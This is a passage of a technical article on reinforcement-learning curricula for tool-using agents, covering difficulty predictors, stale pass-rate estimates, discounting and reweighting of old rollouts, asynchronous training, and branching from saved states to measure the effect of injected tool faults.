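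A weak predictor can still serve as a prior, and its value can be expressed in rollouts. Let r be the correlation between the predictions and the current policy's true pass rates over all the candidate faults. For pass rates estimated from n rollouts each, the squared correlation with the truth is n/(n + κ), where κ is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the variance of p between faults. Setting this equal to r² gives the number of rollouts that would be as informative as the prediction:

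$$n = \kappa\,\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

If the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, the variance of p is 1/12, and κ is 2.

| Correlation with true pass rate | Worth per fault (rollouts) | Worth for 500 faults (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 961 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 4,263 |

A predictor with a correlation of 0.4 provides less information than half a rollout per fault. Running every fault once would give a correlation of 0.58. To replace the eight rollouts in the usual scoring pass, a predictor would need a correlation of about 0.89.

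The predictions may still be worth making. At 40,000 tokens per fault, predictions for all 500 faults use as many tokens as 47 episodes. With a correlation of 0.4, they are worth about four times that many episodes, and with a correlation of 0.225, they are worth about 47. Both correlations come from Krsteski and Meyer's results for difficulty averaged over many agents, so the correlation for one policy's success under faults could well be lower.

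The trainer replaces each fault's uniform prior with one centred on the predicted pass rate, with a total weight of κ/(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.4, this is about 2.4 imaginary rollouts, compared with 2 for the uniform prior. If the predicted pass rate is 0.3 and the agent fails all four rollouts, the estimated pass rate is 0.11, compared with 0.17 under the uniform prior. With a larger weight, real results would take too long to correct a bad prediction.

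Ge and colleagues report a much more useful prior, but for a different quantity, a new agent's ability. They estimated it from the results of other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. Before the agent had attempted anything, this estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks, but after about 40 tasks the prior made little difference. It therefore saves about ten rollouts for the whole benchmark, not for each task. After each result, they chose the next task by maximising predicted p(1 − p), which under the one-parameter formula measures how much a result reveals about the agent's ability. The best task for measuring the agent is therefore also the one with the highest learnability.

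### Using a prediction as a filter

A trainer might instead use predictions to discard faults before running any. This has limited benefit because the most learnable faults are in the middle of the difficulty range. Suppose that among 500 faults the hardest 100 are hopeless and the middle 100 are the most useful, and that predicted and true difficulty are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.4. Discarding the 100 faults with the highest predicted difficulty would remove about 38 of the hopeless ones and 18 of the useful ones, compared with 20 of each if the trainer discarded 100 at random.

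Picking out the useful faults directly is even harder. If she keeps the 250 faults whose predictions are closest to the middle, she keeps about 54 of the 100 useful ones, compared with 50 for a random half. A weak predictor's estimates cluster near the average, so a prediction in the middle can mean that the fault is moderately hard or that the predictor has too little information to judge it.

It is safer to use predictions to order the rollouts than to drop faults without running them. Under the elimination rule, the trainer could run faults with extreme predictions twice instead of four times, and drop them only if both results agree with the prediction.

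### Checking a predictor on a small sample

The value of this depends on the correlation for the trainer's own faults and policy, which she can estimate from a sample. Manoharan and colleagues at PayPal propose a similar check for a model that grades the difficulty of coding sessions, requiring at least 300 human-labeled sessions and a minimum level of agreement between the model and the labelers. For a curriculum, the right comparison is with measured pass rates, since people may also misjudge how hard a fault is for an agent.

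With 400 episodes, a tenth of a full scoring pass, the trainer could run 50 random faults eight times each or 200 random faults twice each. The second option is better because the larger sample is more likely to show that the predictor works at all. If the true correlation is 0.4, noise in the measured pass rates lowers the observed correlation to about 0.36 with eight rollouts per fault and 0.28 with two, but the standard error is about 0.12 with 50 faults and only 0.07 with 200. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of n/(n + κ), where n is the number of rollouts per fault, corrects for this noise on average. The divisor is 0.71 for two rollouts.

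The sample must be random, because faults selected by the predictor would have a narrower range of predictions and give a misleading correlation. The trainer should also check that the predictor can separate faults within the same task, not just hard tasks from easy ones. If the 200 faults consist of four from each of 50 tasks, she can subtract each task's average from both the predictions and the results before computing the correlation. A predictor that only separates hard tasks from easy ones will then have a correlation of about zero.

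The same sample can correct overconfidence. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed success rates. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its finished work was correct, the average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 42 points to 1. But the curve preserves the order of the predictions, so it can't improve the ranking. If the original predictions contain almost no information, scaling turns them into nearly the same number for every fault.

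The sample can also be used to train a predictor instead of testing one, as can the results that the agent's training already produces. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small text model that learns from the current policy's rewards during training, without separately labelled data or extra rollouts for scoring. Such a model learns how difficult tasks are for the current policy, which a general-purpose model's rating does not capture. To predict the difficulty of faults, it would need enough examples of different failures on the same task to learn the effect of the failure and not just the difficulty of the task.

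## How quickly do difficulty scores go out of date?

A pass rate depends on both the fault and the policy, so every training update makes the stored pass rates slightly wrong. This error is called *staleness*. Trainers accept some of it because the old rollouts have already been run, and averaging over more rollouts reduces sampling noise.

Suppose a fault's true pass rate is 0.3 when the trainer scores it, then rises to 0.7 while the stored pass rate stays at 0.3. The size of the resulting error depends on which score the trainer uses. Learnability, p(1 − p), is 0.21 at both pass rates, so the stored score happens to still be correct. But if the agent succeeds 95% of the time without the fault, the fault effect has fallen from 0.65 to 0.25, and the stored value is more than twice the true one. If the pass rate then reaches 0.95, true learnability drops to about 0.05, but the stored 0.21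 still makes the fault look like one of the best, and two thirds of the groups run on it will produce no update.

Re-running the fault during training helps only if the trainer also decides how much of the old data to keep. Suppose she runs it eight times at each of 11 points as the pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.04, then estimates the final pass rate.

| Rollouts averaged | Sampling noise | Bias | Typical error |
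|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Latest 16 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Latest 32 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Latest 48 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| All 88 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.21 |

Averaging all 88 rollouts gives a worse estimate than averaging only the latest eight. Averaging the latest 32 or so gives the best estimate here. If the pass rate rose by 0.01 per round instead of 0.04, the best number of rollouts to average would be about 70.

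### How wrong the estimates become

*DARE* tested several methods of estimating a problem's failure rate against the rate in fresh rollouts from the current policy, while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 35,500 mathematics problems with groups of eight rollouts. Failure rates from two independent sets of fresh rollouts differed by about 0.17 on average, which the paper calls the intrinsic error. Every existing method had a mean error above 0.25, or about two rollouts in eight, and the errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps.

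Only that growth is clearly due to staleness. Some of the estimators, such as asking the model to rate its own chances, were probably inaccurate from the start. The fresh rollouts used as the reference are also noisy. If two sets of them differ by 0.17, each is typically about 0.12 from the truth, so even a perfect estimator would appear to have an error of about 0.12.

In another check, each method picked problems with an estimated success rate of 50%. The table gives the average distance between the measured success rate on those problems and 50%. It also gives the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, after training on the problems each method picked.

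| How problems were chosen | Average distance from 50% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.37 | 67.4% |
| The model's own rating | 0.37 | 69.8% |
| Entropy of a short opening passage | 0.31 | 69.0% |
| Failure rate in stored rollouts | 0.30 | 67.9% |
| Discounted Beta distribution | 0.28 | 69.7% |
| Similarity to freshly tested problems | 0.27–0.28 | 69.4% |
| DARE's reweighted rollouts | 0.19 | 69.8% |
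| Fresh rollouts | 0.17 | not reported |

Most of the selective methods reached a given accuracy in fewer steps and less time than random selection, but the final accuracies were close. The model's own ratings were no better than chance at identifying suitable problems, yet training on the problems selected with them gave the same final accuracy as using DARE's much better estimates. With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences in final accuracy could all be noise. Better difficulty estimates may therefore save training time without producing a noticeably better agent.

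DARE's full system reached 72.6%, but it also gives hard problems extra rollouts and hints, and rewards short answers on easy ones. The paper reports larger gains for a 7-billion-parameter model, but those are hard to trust. The baseline scores in that comparison are identical to the 1.5-billion model's on all four benchmarks the two tables share.

### Letting old results fade

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, tested difficulty scores that are never updated. They measured the untrained model's pass rate on every problem and used those rates to choose problems throughout training. The model did reasonably well early on, but later its accuracy fell and the stored rates matched its actual success rates less and less.

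Their own method, MoPPS, keeps a Beta distribution for each problem and shrinks the old counts towards the prior before adding new results. If a problem has just had k rollouts with s successes, the new parameters are

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + (k-s)$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the prior's parameters and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old evidence that survives. With λ at 0.5, the latest eight rollouts count in full, the eight before them count half, and so on. The total never exceeds 18 with a uniform prior, so the estimate can always move. In the example of the rising pass rate, this gives a typical error of about 0.10, as good as the best window in the table, and the trainer doesn't need to store the individual results.

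Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error $\epsilon_t$ when the true pass rate moves by at most δ per step:

$$\epsilon_t < \lambda(\epsilon_{t-1} + \delta) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2} + \eta$$

The allowance η covers sampling noise and shrinks as k grows. Applying the bound repeatedly gives a limit of 1/2 + (λδ + η)/(1 − λ), which is always above 0.5. Guessing 0.5 for every problem can't be wrong by more than 0.5, so the theorem doesn't show that the estimates are useful. The experiments are better evidence, because the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates stayed above 0.5 across mathematics, number puzzles and geometry, and generally improved during training.

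The right λ depends on how much new data arrives, because fading half of the old evidence makes little sense if only one rollout replaces it. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, use a discount that adapts. Their system, ReSkill, trains agents on multi-turn tasks while testing two versions of the written advice the agent receives. It keeps a Beta distribution for the success rate of each version, and when n new episodes arrive, it multiplies the old counts by

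$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n/M}$$

If M is 16, two new episodes leave 89% of the old evidence's weight, while 16 leave half. If n is constant, the discounted weight of the old evidence settles at exactly M rollouts, whatever n is, so M is the length of the estimator's memory. He et al. choose the value of M that would best have predicted the rewards in earlier rounds of testing, rather than setting it by hand.

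Nobody appears to have used this discount for fault difficulty, though the same formula would apply. The discount depends on the number of new episodes rather than on how much the policy has changed, so a large policy update followed by one rollout would leave nearly all the outdated evidence in place.

### Reweighting old rollouts

DARE tries to correct old rollouts instead of fading them. If the current policy is more likely than the old one to produce a particular stored rollout, that rollout should count for more. The current policy rereads each stored rollout, and the method compares the probabilities of its tokens under the two policies:

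$$w_k = \exp\left(\text{clip}\left(\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(o_{k,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{k,t})},\; -c,\; c\right)\right), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $o_{k,t}$ is token t of rollout k, each probability depends on everything before that token, and $r_k$ is 1 for success. DARE estimates the failure rate, which is 1 minus $\hat{p}$. With c at 4, clipping keeps the weights between 0.018 and 55. The estimate uses *importance weighting*, a standard way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another.

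Suppose there are four stored rollouts, two successes and two failures. The current policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce the first success, equally likely to produce the second, and half as likely to produce each failure. The weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the estimated pass rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4 without any new rollouts.

Uneven weights make the estimate depend on fewer rollouts. DARE measures this with the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_k)^2 / \sum w_k^2$, which is 2.9 for these four. If it falls below 3, DARE ignores the stored rollouts and predicts the difficulty from similar problems. In a test with groups of eight, DARE used the stored rollouts for 89% of problems at this threshold, with an error of 0.19 (shown in the table above). Using them for nearly all problems raised the error to 0.22, and a threshold of 5 raised it to 0.25. The unweighted stored failure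 rate had an error of 0.30, but this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of weighting, because the unweighted method guessed 0.5 for problems with no stored rollouts, while DARE used its prediction from similar problems.

The weights depend heavily on length, because the log-ratios add up over the whole rollout. The answers in DARE's tests averaged about 630 tokens. If the current policy makes tokens slightly more likely, with an average log-ratio of 0.001 per token, the weight is $e^{0.63}$, or about 1.9. An agent that writes 400 tokens in each of 50 calls produces 20,000 tokens, not counting the tool replies, which neither policy generated. At the same average log-ratio, its weight before clipping is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the average is −0.001 instead, the weight is $e^{-20}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

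One old episode could therefore determine almost the whole estimate, even with clipping at 4. If one of eight episodes reaches the upper limit and the other seven reach the lower one, that episode still gets 99.8% of the total weight. The effective sample size is then close to 1, so the estimate fails the check.

It can also fail without warning. If all eight episodes reach the lower limit, they get equal weights, so the effective sample size is 8, the maximum, and the corrected estimate equals the old pass rate. This is probably the more common case for long episodes, because the total log-ratio can't be positive on average over rollouts from the old policy, which are by definition the ones it tended to produce. A trainer using this method on agents should count how many weights reach a limit as well as check the effective sample size.

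DARE's theoretical guarantee doesn't help here either, because at 95% confidence it requires more than 6,000 stored rollouts per problem, even for mathematics. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be loose and relies on the effective sample size in practice.

### Faults that nobody re-runs

Fading and reweighting both need rollouts, and a fault that the curriculum has dropped gets none. Its score can therefore stay at zero long after the agent has learned to recover from it.

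MoPPS has this problem in a mild form. It uses Thompson sampling, so it can always return to a rejected problem, but it updates a problem's counts only when it selects that problem. A fault with eight failures and no successes has a 1% chance of drawing a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6, and until the fault is run again, that chance stays the same however much the agent improves. A simple remedy is to gradually reduce every fault's counts during training, including those of faults that haven't been run recently. When the eight failures count as four, the chance rises to 7%, and when they count as two, it rises to 15%.

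DARE is more exposed to out-of-date scores. It draws problems with probability proportional to a symmetric Beta density centred on 0.5, which the paper says keeps easy and hard problems in training. But with the setting used in its experiments, a problem with an estimated failure rate of 0.7 is about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one at 0.5. A problem with an estimated rate of exactly 1, such as one with eight failures in eight stored rollouts, is never drawn.

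Prioritized Level Replay deals with the problem directly by giving a bonus for age. As Jiang describes, it records when it last sampled each level as well as the level's latest score. The probability of choosing level i next is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

where $P_S(i)$ is the probability based on scores alone, c is the current episode number, and $C_i$ is the number of the episode when the level was last sampled. A share ρ of the choices therefore ignores the scores and favours whatever has waited longest. Jiang's grid-maze experiments set ρ to 0.3.

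Choosing by age spreads the visits more evenly than choosing at random. With random choices, about 5% of the gaps between visits to a fault would be more than three times the average gap. With choices proportional to age, that falls to about 0.1%.

This works well in a maze, where each choice takes one short episode, but group-relative training needs a group of rollouts for each choice. With 500 faults and ρ at 0.3, a fault that always scores badly would get a group about once every 1,300 to 1,700 choices. The Bench2Robust run described earlier would include about 2,800 groups, so it would return to each such fault only about twice.

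The trainer can check rejected faults more often by running them once or twice instead of eight times. Reserving 10% of the roughly 22,500 faulty episodes in Bench2Robust for 400 rejected faults would give each fault between five and six single rollouts, spread over training. A single rollout can be enough because any success is new information when the agent has always failed before. If the true pass rate has risen to 0.5, two rollouts have a 75% chance of including at least one success. The trainer can then run a fresh group after a success, which an unrecoverable fault never produces.

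Most of the reserve should go to faults that were too hard, since an improving agent is more likely to start solving those than to start failing on faults it has mastered. A few checks on the easy faults are still worthwhile in case the agent forgets how to handle them.

### When to measure again

The most thorough approach is to measure every problem at every step, and dynamic sampling, which Qu and colleagues used for comparison, comes close to this. At each step it runs more problems than it needs and keeps those whose rollouts include both successes and failures. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this took 2.9 million rollouts and reached an average accuracy of 52.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. MoPPS, which gives older results less weight, reached 51.8% with 737,000 rollouts, about a quarter as many. Random selection with the same number of rollouts reached 48.6%, but performance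 collapsed during that run, which makes both selective methods look better by comparison. For this model, measuring afresh improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over discounting old results.

A trainer can also measure the difficulty of a sample and predict the rest. One method tested in DARE runs 256 reference problems eight times each at every step and estimates the difficulty of the others from their similarity to these. That takes 2,048 rollouts per step, so two steps would take as many rollouts as scoring all 500 faults. An agent trainer could do this only at long intervals.

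How often to rescore faults depends on how fast pass rates change compared with the noise in the scores. A fixed schedule, such as one full scoring pass in every tenth of the training run, is easy to plan but doesn't account for this. In Bench2Robust, pass rates on the nine kinds of failure rose by between 1 and 12.5 percentage points over training. A score from eight rollouts has a standard error of up to 18 points. If pass rates on individual faults changed no more than these averages, noise would still cause more error than staleness in the first day's scores on the last day of training, and adding rollouts to those scores would be better than replacing them. Pass rates on individual combinations of task and fault probably changed more, since an average can hide tasks that went from never solved to nearly always solved.

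The trainer can check whether the scores are out of date by re-running a small random sample of faults. Twenty-five faults with eight rollouts each take 200 episodes, a twentieth of a full pass. If the faults' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling noise gives the average change in pass rate a standard error of about 4 points. An average rise of 10 points would usually show up, and the trainer could then schedule a full pass. A rise of 3 points wouldn't show up, but it would matter little. The sample needs to include rejected faults, or the check would miss any that have become useful.

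The earlier grid-world experiments with ProCuRL suggest that infrequent measurement can be good enough. Re-estimating pass rates less often saved over 90% of the environment steps, and the agents solved only slightly fewer tasks.

### Rollouts that are old before they are used

In large training systems, some rollouts are stale before anyone can use them. *Asynchronous* training lets some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the model, so that nobody waits for the slowest episode. By the time an episode reaches the trainer, the policy may have changed several times. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split the delay into two parts. Let $\bar{v}$ be the policy's version number averaged over the tokens of an episode. If the episode finished when the trainer was at version c, and the trainer uses it at version j, the average lag is

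$$j - \bar{v} = (c - \bar{v}) + (j - c)$$

The first part of the lag builds up while the agent is still working, and the second while the finished episode waits in a queue. Suppose an episode starts at version 100 and ends at version 104, with its tokens spread evenly over the five versions, and then waits until version 107. The average lag is 5 versions, 2 from the episode itself and 3 from the wait. The episode's outcome doesn't measure the pass rate of any single policy, because five policies each generated part of the episode.

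When Li and colleagues admitted rollouts with more lag, an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly at first, most noticeably with a limit of eight versions. Discarding the stalest rollouts whenever too many are waiting can remove the harder tasks first, because hard tasks tend to take longer and so build up more lag. In a test with tool-using agents and a fixed policy, groups with lower accuracy tended to be staler.

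A run that did discard by age was consistent with this. Late in training, it earned higher rewards on its training problems than ordinary synchronous training did, but its test accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 41.1%. Li and colleagues say only that the higher reward may partly reflect easier training data.

Their method, PACE (unrelated to the PACE cited earlier), discards surplus rollouts but judges their age differently. When the policy changes in the middle of an episode, PACE recomputes the log-probabilities of the agent's tokens so far under the new version and takes the average absolute change per token. Averaging keeps this measure from exploding the way importance weights do. PACE then decides how much of the lag from generation to count by comparing the change with that in other recent rollouts. It counts about 1% of this lag for a rollout at the 25th percentile of change and about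 99% for one at the 75th. It always counts waiting time in full.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the multi-turn setting, the agent could also run code for up to eight turns.

| Training method | Single-turn, 8 billion parameters | Multi-turn with code, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, discarding by age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
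| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In the single-turn experiments, PACE took 28 seconds per training step and synchronous training took 97. In the multi-turn setting, discarding data by age produced most of the gain on its own, so any harm from losing harder tasks was small compared with the harm from stale data. The multi-turn comparison isn't entirely fair, because the run that discarded nothing had two processors generating rollouts and the PACE runs had four.

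Discarding old episodes can also distort the estimated pass rate of a single fault. Suppose the agent survives a fault half the time, its failures take longer, and the system discards half of those failures as too old. The pass rate estimated from the remaining episodes is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The trainer can avoid this by recording every outcome, along with the policy versions that produced it, before the system decides which episodes to train on. An episode that is too old for a weight update can still count toward the fault's score, but less than a recent one.

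## Can branching from a saved state measure a fault's effect more cheaply?

Most of the rollouts counted so far repeat the same work. To measure how a timeout at the thirtieth call affects an agent, a trainer has to run the first 30 calls every time, although the timeout changes nothing until the thirtieth reply. Branching avoids this repetition. The trainer runs the agent until it makes the call that the fault will affect. Before the tool replies, she saves a *snapshot* of the environment's state and everything the agent has read and written. She then continues the episode from the snapshot several times with the fault and several times with a normal reply. The difference between the two success rates estimates the fault's effect from that state, and she averages it over snapshots from several fresh episodes.

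This saves calls in two ways. The *prefix*, the part of the episode before the snapshot, runs only once for all its continuations. Random variation in the prefix also cancels out of the comparison, at least partly. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong customer at the fifth call and will therefore probably fail whether or not the payment service times out. In independent episodes, that mistake may occur only in those with the timeout and make the timeout look harmful, whereas with branching it is in the prefix that both sides share.

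### How noisy is a branched estimate?

Let c be the agent's chance of success from a saved state if the tool works, and f its chance if the tool fails. Both vary from one prefix to another. The variance of the effect between prefixes is

$$B = \text{Var}(c - f)$$

A *pair* is one clean and one faulty continuation from the same state. Even from a fixed state, the difference between their outcomes is random, with an average variance of

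$$W = E[c(1-c) + f(1-f)]$$

Averaging K pairs from one prefix reduces this part to W/K but leaves B as it was, because all K pairs started from the same place. Averaging over m independent prefixes divides both parts by m, so the variance of the final estimate is

$$\frac{B + W/K}{m}$$

With independent episodes, the variance for one clean and one faulty run is W + Var(c) + Var(f). Since B equals Var(c) + Var(f) − 2Cov(c, f), a branched pair has 2Cov(c, f) less variance. Branching therefore reduces variance only to the extent that prefixes that are good for the clean continuation are also good for the faulty one.

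The best K depends on the costs. If a prefix costs $C_1$ calls and a pair costs $C_2$, the trainer wants the smallest product of variance and cost:

$$(B + W/K)(C_1 + KC_2) = BC_1 + WC_2 + KBC_2 + \frac{WC_1}{K}$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

Long prefixes and noisy continuations favour more pairs per snapshot. Large differences between prefixes favour more snapshots.

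### A fault at call 30 of 50

Nobody appears to have measured B and W for tool faults, so this example assumes that B is 0.02, W is 0.30, and a pair of independent episodes has a variance of 0.40. The 0.40 fits an agent that succeeds 80% of the time without the fault and 60% with it. The prefix takes 30 calls and a pair of branches takes 2 × 20 = 40, so the best K is √(0.75 × 15), or about 3.4. The table shows what is needed to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1.

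| Design | Prefixes | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent episodes, 40 pairs | none shared | 4,000 |
| 1 pair per prefix | 32 | 2,240 |
| 2 pairs per prefix | 17 | 1,870 |
| 3 pairs per prefix | 12 | 1,800 |
| 10 pairs per prefix | 5 | 2,150 |

Branching with three pairs per prefix takes 55% fewer calls than independent episodes, and any K from two to ten does nearly as well. An error of 0.1 is still large for an effect of 0.2, and reaching the earlier standard of 80% power would take about twice as many calls with either design. After a few prefixes, the trainer can check her assumptions by estimating W from the spread among continuations from one state and B + W/K from the spread among prefix averages.

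If B were 0.10 and the other two variances stayed the same, the covariance would be zero and no luck would cancel. Twenty-five prefixes with two pairs each would then take 2,750 calls, and the entire reduction in calls would come from running each prefix only once.

Branching from a single snapshot 40 times with the fault and 40 times without it takes 1,630 calls, but the standard error is 0.17 because all the pairs share whatever was unusual about that prefix. For example, an agent might recover every time if it had read the refund policy before the snapshot, and never if it hadn't. A trainer would probably not notice the problem, because calculating the standard error from the spread among the 40 pairs alone would give 0.09.

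The number of calls needed depends heavily on where the fault occurs. With the same B and W, a fault at call 45 would take about 750 calls to measure, and one at call 5 would take about 3,000. The early fault would probably take even more, because less random variation builds up in five calls and branching therefore has less to cancel.

Branching helps most with faults that often fail to trigger. Suppose the agent calls the payment service in only half of its episodes. A trainer using independent episodes has to run twice as many, for a total of 8,000 calls, to get 40 of each kind that reach the payment call. With branching, she wastes one 50-call episode for each usable prefix, but every continuation after that contains the fault. Eight prefixes with five pairs each are enough, which takes 2,240 calls including the wasted episodes.

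Several faults can also share a snapshot. If ten kinds of fault could occur at the same call, the trainer can run three clean continuations from each of the 12 prefixes, plus three faulty ones for each kind. This takes 828 calls per fault. Independent episodes would take 2,200 calls per fault, even if all ten faults shared one set of clean runs.

Counting calls overstates how much branching saves, because late calls use more tokens than early ones. If the model rereads its whole history at every call, the last 20 calls of a 50-call episode use 64% of its tokens, and the saving in the example drops from 55% to 37%. Software that stores the model's computations for the shared prefix recovers much of the difference.

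### Branching to decide which actions deserve credit

Several recent methods train agents on branched rollouts, but they use the branches to evaluate the agent's actions rather than faults. The closest to this calculation is *Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO; He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). BPO first runs one complete episode, called the backbone. It then restores the environment to a few steps along the backbone and lets the agent choose again at each one and continue to the end. The continuations from one step are called *siblings*, and each sibling's advantage is its return minus the average return of the others.

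The paper's variance theorem uses the same split as the formula above. Let σ² be the average variance of the return once the agent has reached the branch point, and ν² the variance between prefixes in the expected return from that point. With K rollouts, the two advantages have variances

$$\text{independent: } \frac{K}{K-1}(\sigma^2 + \nu^2), \qquad \text{siblings: } \frac{K}{K-1}\sigma^2$$

Sharing the prefix removes ν². The reduction is larger when the branch point is later, because the prefix has already determined more of the outcome. The theorem covers the advantage of one action, not the whole weight update. The update still depends on which backbone the agent happened to produce, and extra siblings don't reduce that dependence, just as extra pairs don't reduce B.

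The variance of the gradient's size was 42% of GRPO's early in training and 58% near the end. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Environment | GRPO | VinePPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1% | 63.5% | 67.8% |
| ALFWorld | 60.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.0% | 25.1% | 29.8% |

The abstract reports gains of 3.6 to 6.1 points over GRPO and RLOO, but the paper's own results work out to gains of 4.8 to 5.9 points over GRPO and 7.0 to 8.1 over RLOO, including a fourth test with an 8-billion-parameter model. BPO also reached GRPO's final performance in about 39% fewer updates. On SWE-bench Verified, 94% of BPO's training steps had a usable advantage, compared with 71% under GRPO.

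It is less clear whether the methods had equal compute. The paper matches them by the number of returns, with eight for GRPO, but BPO's WebShop score is identical to its score in a separate test with 13 returns. A rule in Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, helps to settle this. A branch that starts at a random turn costs about half a full rollout on average, so M initial episodes with N branches each cost as much as G full rollouts when

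$$M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right) \approx G$$

By this rule, one backbone and 12 branches amount to about seven full rollouts, so GRPO's eight rollouts would be a fair comparison if BPO's branch points are spread fairly evenly. More returns alone don't explain the gain, since an unbranched version with 13 returns reached only 62.4%.

Zou and colleagues use their trees to pass final rewards back to each turn, again to judge actions. By their rule, a branch takes half an episode on average, so with the compute for eight full episodes, a trainer could run two and branch six times from each. She would get 14 outcomes but only two independent starts. When she is measuring a fault, she knows where it occurs and can use the actual length of the continuation instead of the average. A continuation from call 30 of 50 takes 40% of the compute of a full episode.

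### Where to branch

If the trainer has already decided which call to break, that call determines the branch point. Otherwise, the trainer must choose where to branch, as these methods do, because breaking a call when the agent has already failed or nearly finished will reveal little.

BPO branches where the agent is most uncertain about its next action. It computes the entropy of the model's first-token prediction at each decision and picks the steps with the highest values, at least 64 tokens apart. On WebShop, this gave 67.8%, compared with 65.2% for evenly spaced branch points, 64.5% for random ones and 60.8% for the steps with the lowest entropy. Using a separate value network to help choose the steps gave a slightly higher result, 68.4%, but took much more compute.

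*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide because it reflects how many ways there are to word the next step, not whether the step affects the outcome. Its alternative, belief-shift branching, interrupts a finished solution at up to 16 points with a short phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the model's probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the distributions at two consecutive points and m is their average, the change in belief is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

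$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method branches just before the segment with the largest change. To test this, the researchers measured how the true chance of success changed along a solution by running 16 completions from each of many points in it. In one example, ten forks chosen by belief shift covered 3.6 times as much of that change as ten chosen by entropy. Six of the entropy forks fell where the model was already certain to succeed. A belief-shift signal ranked first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

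In training, belief-shift branching beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.6 points in mathematics for one 7-billion-parameter model, and the probes added about 1% to the compute of a training step. All this evidence comes from single-turn mathematics and code. An agent cancelling an order has no final answer to ask about, so a trainer would have to ask something like whether the order will end up cancelled. The two papers' findings also conflict less than they seem to, because BPO measures entropy only between actions, where different first words often mean different tool calls.

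### Has anyone measured a fault this way?

No published curriculum appears to score faults by branching, although several tools for explaining agent failures contain the necessary parts. The closest design is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tests whether a language model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. The environment is a simulated back office for an online shop. The software restores the state before the chosen step, substitutes the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations from the same state with the agent's own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which is a fault effect with the sign reversed.

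The control was essential. All 62 runs in the test had failed, and in each case the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task. But when Canale and Soulis restored the runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, those successes could have been credited to the change being tested. A trainer who compared faulty continuations with the one clean outcome she already had would make the opposite mistake if that clean run happened to succeed, because she would blame the fault for every failure that followed it, including those that would have happened anyway.

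These results also allow a rough estimate of B. The best model's repairs raised success by 51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. Over 62 runs, that interval implies a variance of about 0.21 between runs, of which at most 0.06 can be noise from having only five pairs per run. B would then be at least 0.15, far above the 0.02 in the example. The runs came from different tasks and each got a different repair, so prefixes of a single task should vary much less. But a trainer who wants the average effect of a timeout over many tasks is in a similar position to Canale and Soulis, and would probably do best with one or two pairs per snapshot.

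*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar control, in which the agent makes the same decision again, and reports a distribution of outcomes instead of a single replay. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) changes the environment rather than the agent, which is closer to a fault. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search tool returned and continues from the logged conversation, repeating this for every document at every search step. The paper attributes any later difference in the agent's behaviour to the missing document. This attribution is justified only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, which real agents don't do even at temperature 0.

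*AgentCheck* (2026) injects a fault by recording the tool replies from a clean run, then running the agent again on those replies with one altered. It then finds the first point where the two runs diverge. This needs no snapshot, but the agent regenerates the steps before the fault, so the runs can diverge before reaching it. An agent that recovers from the fault is also likely to make calls that the clean run never made, and the recording has no replies for those.

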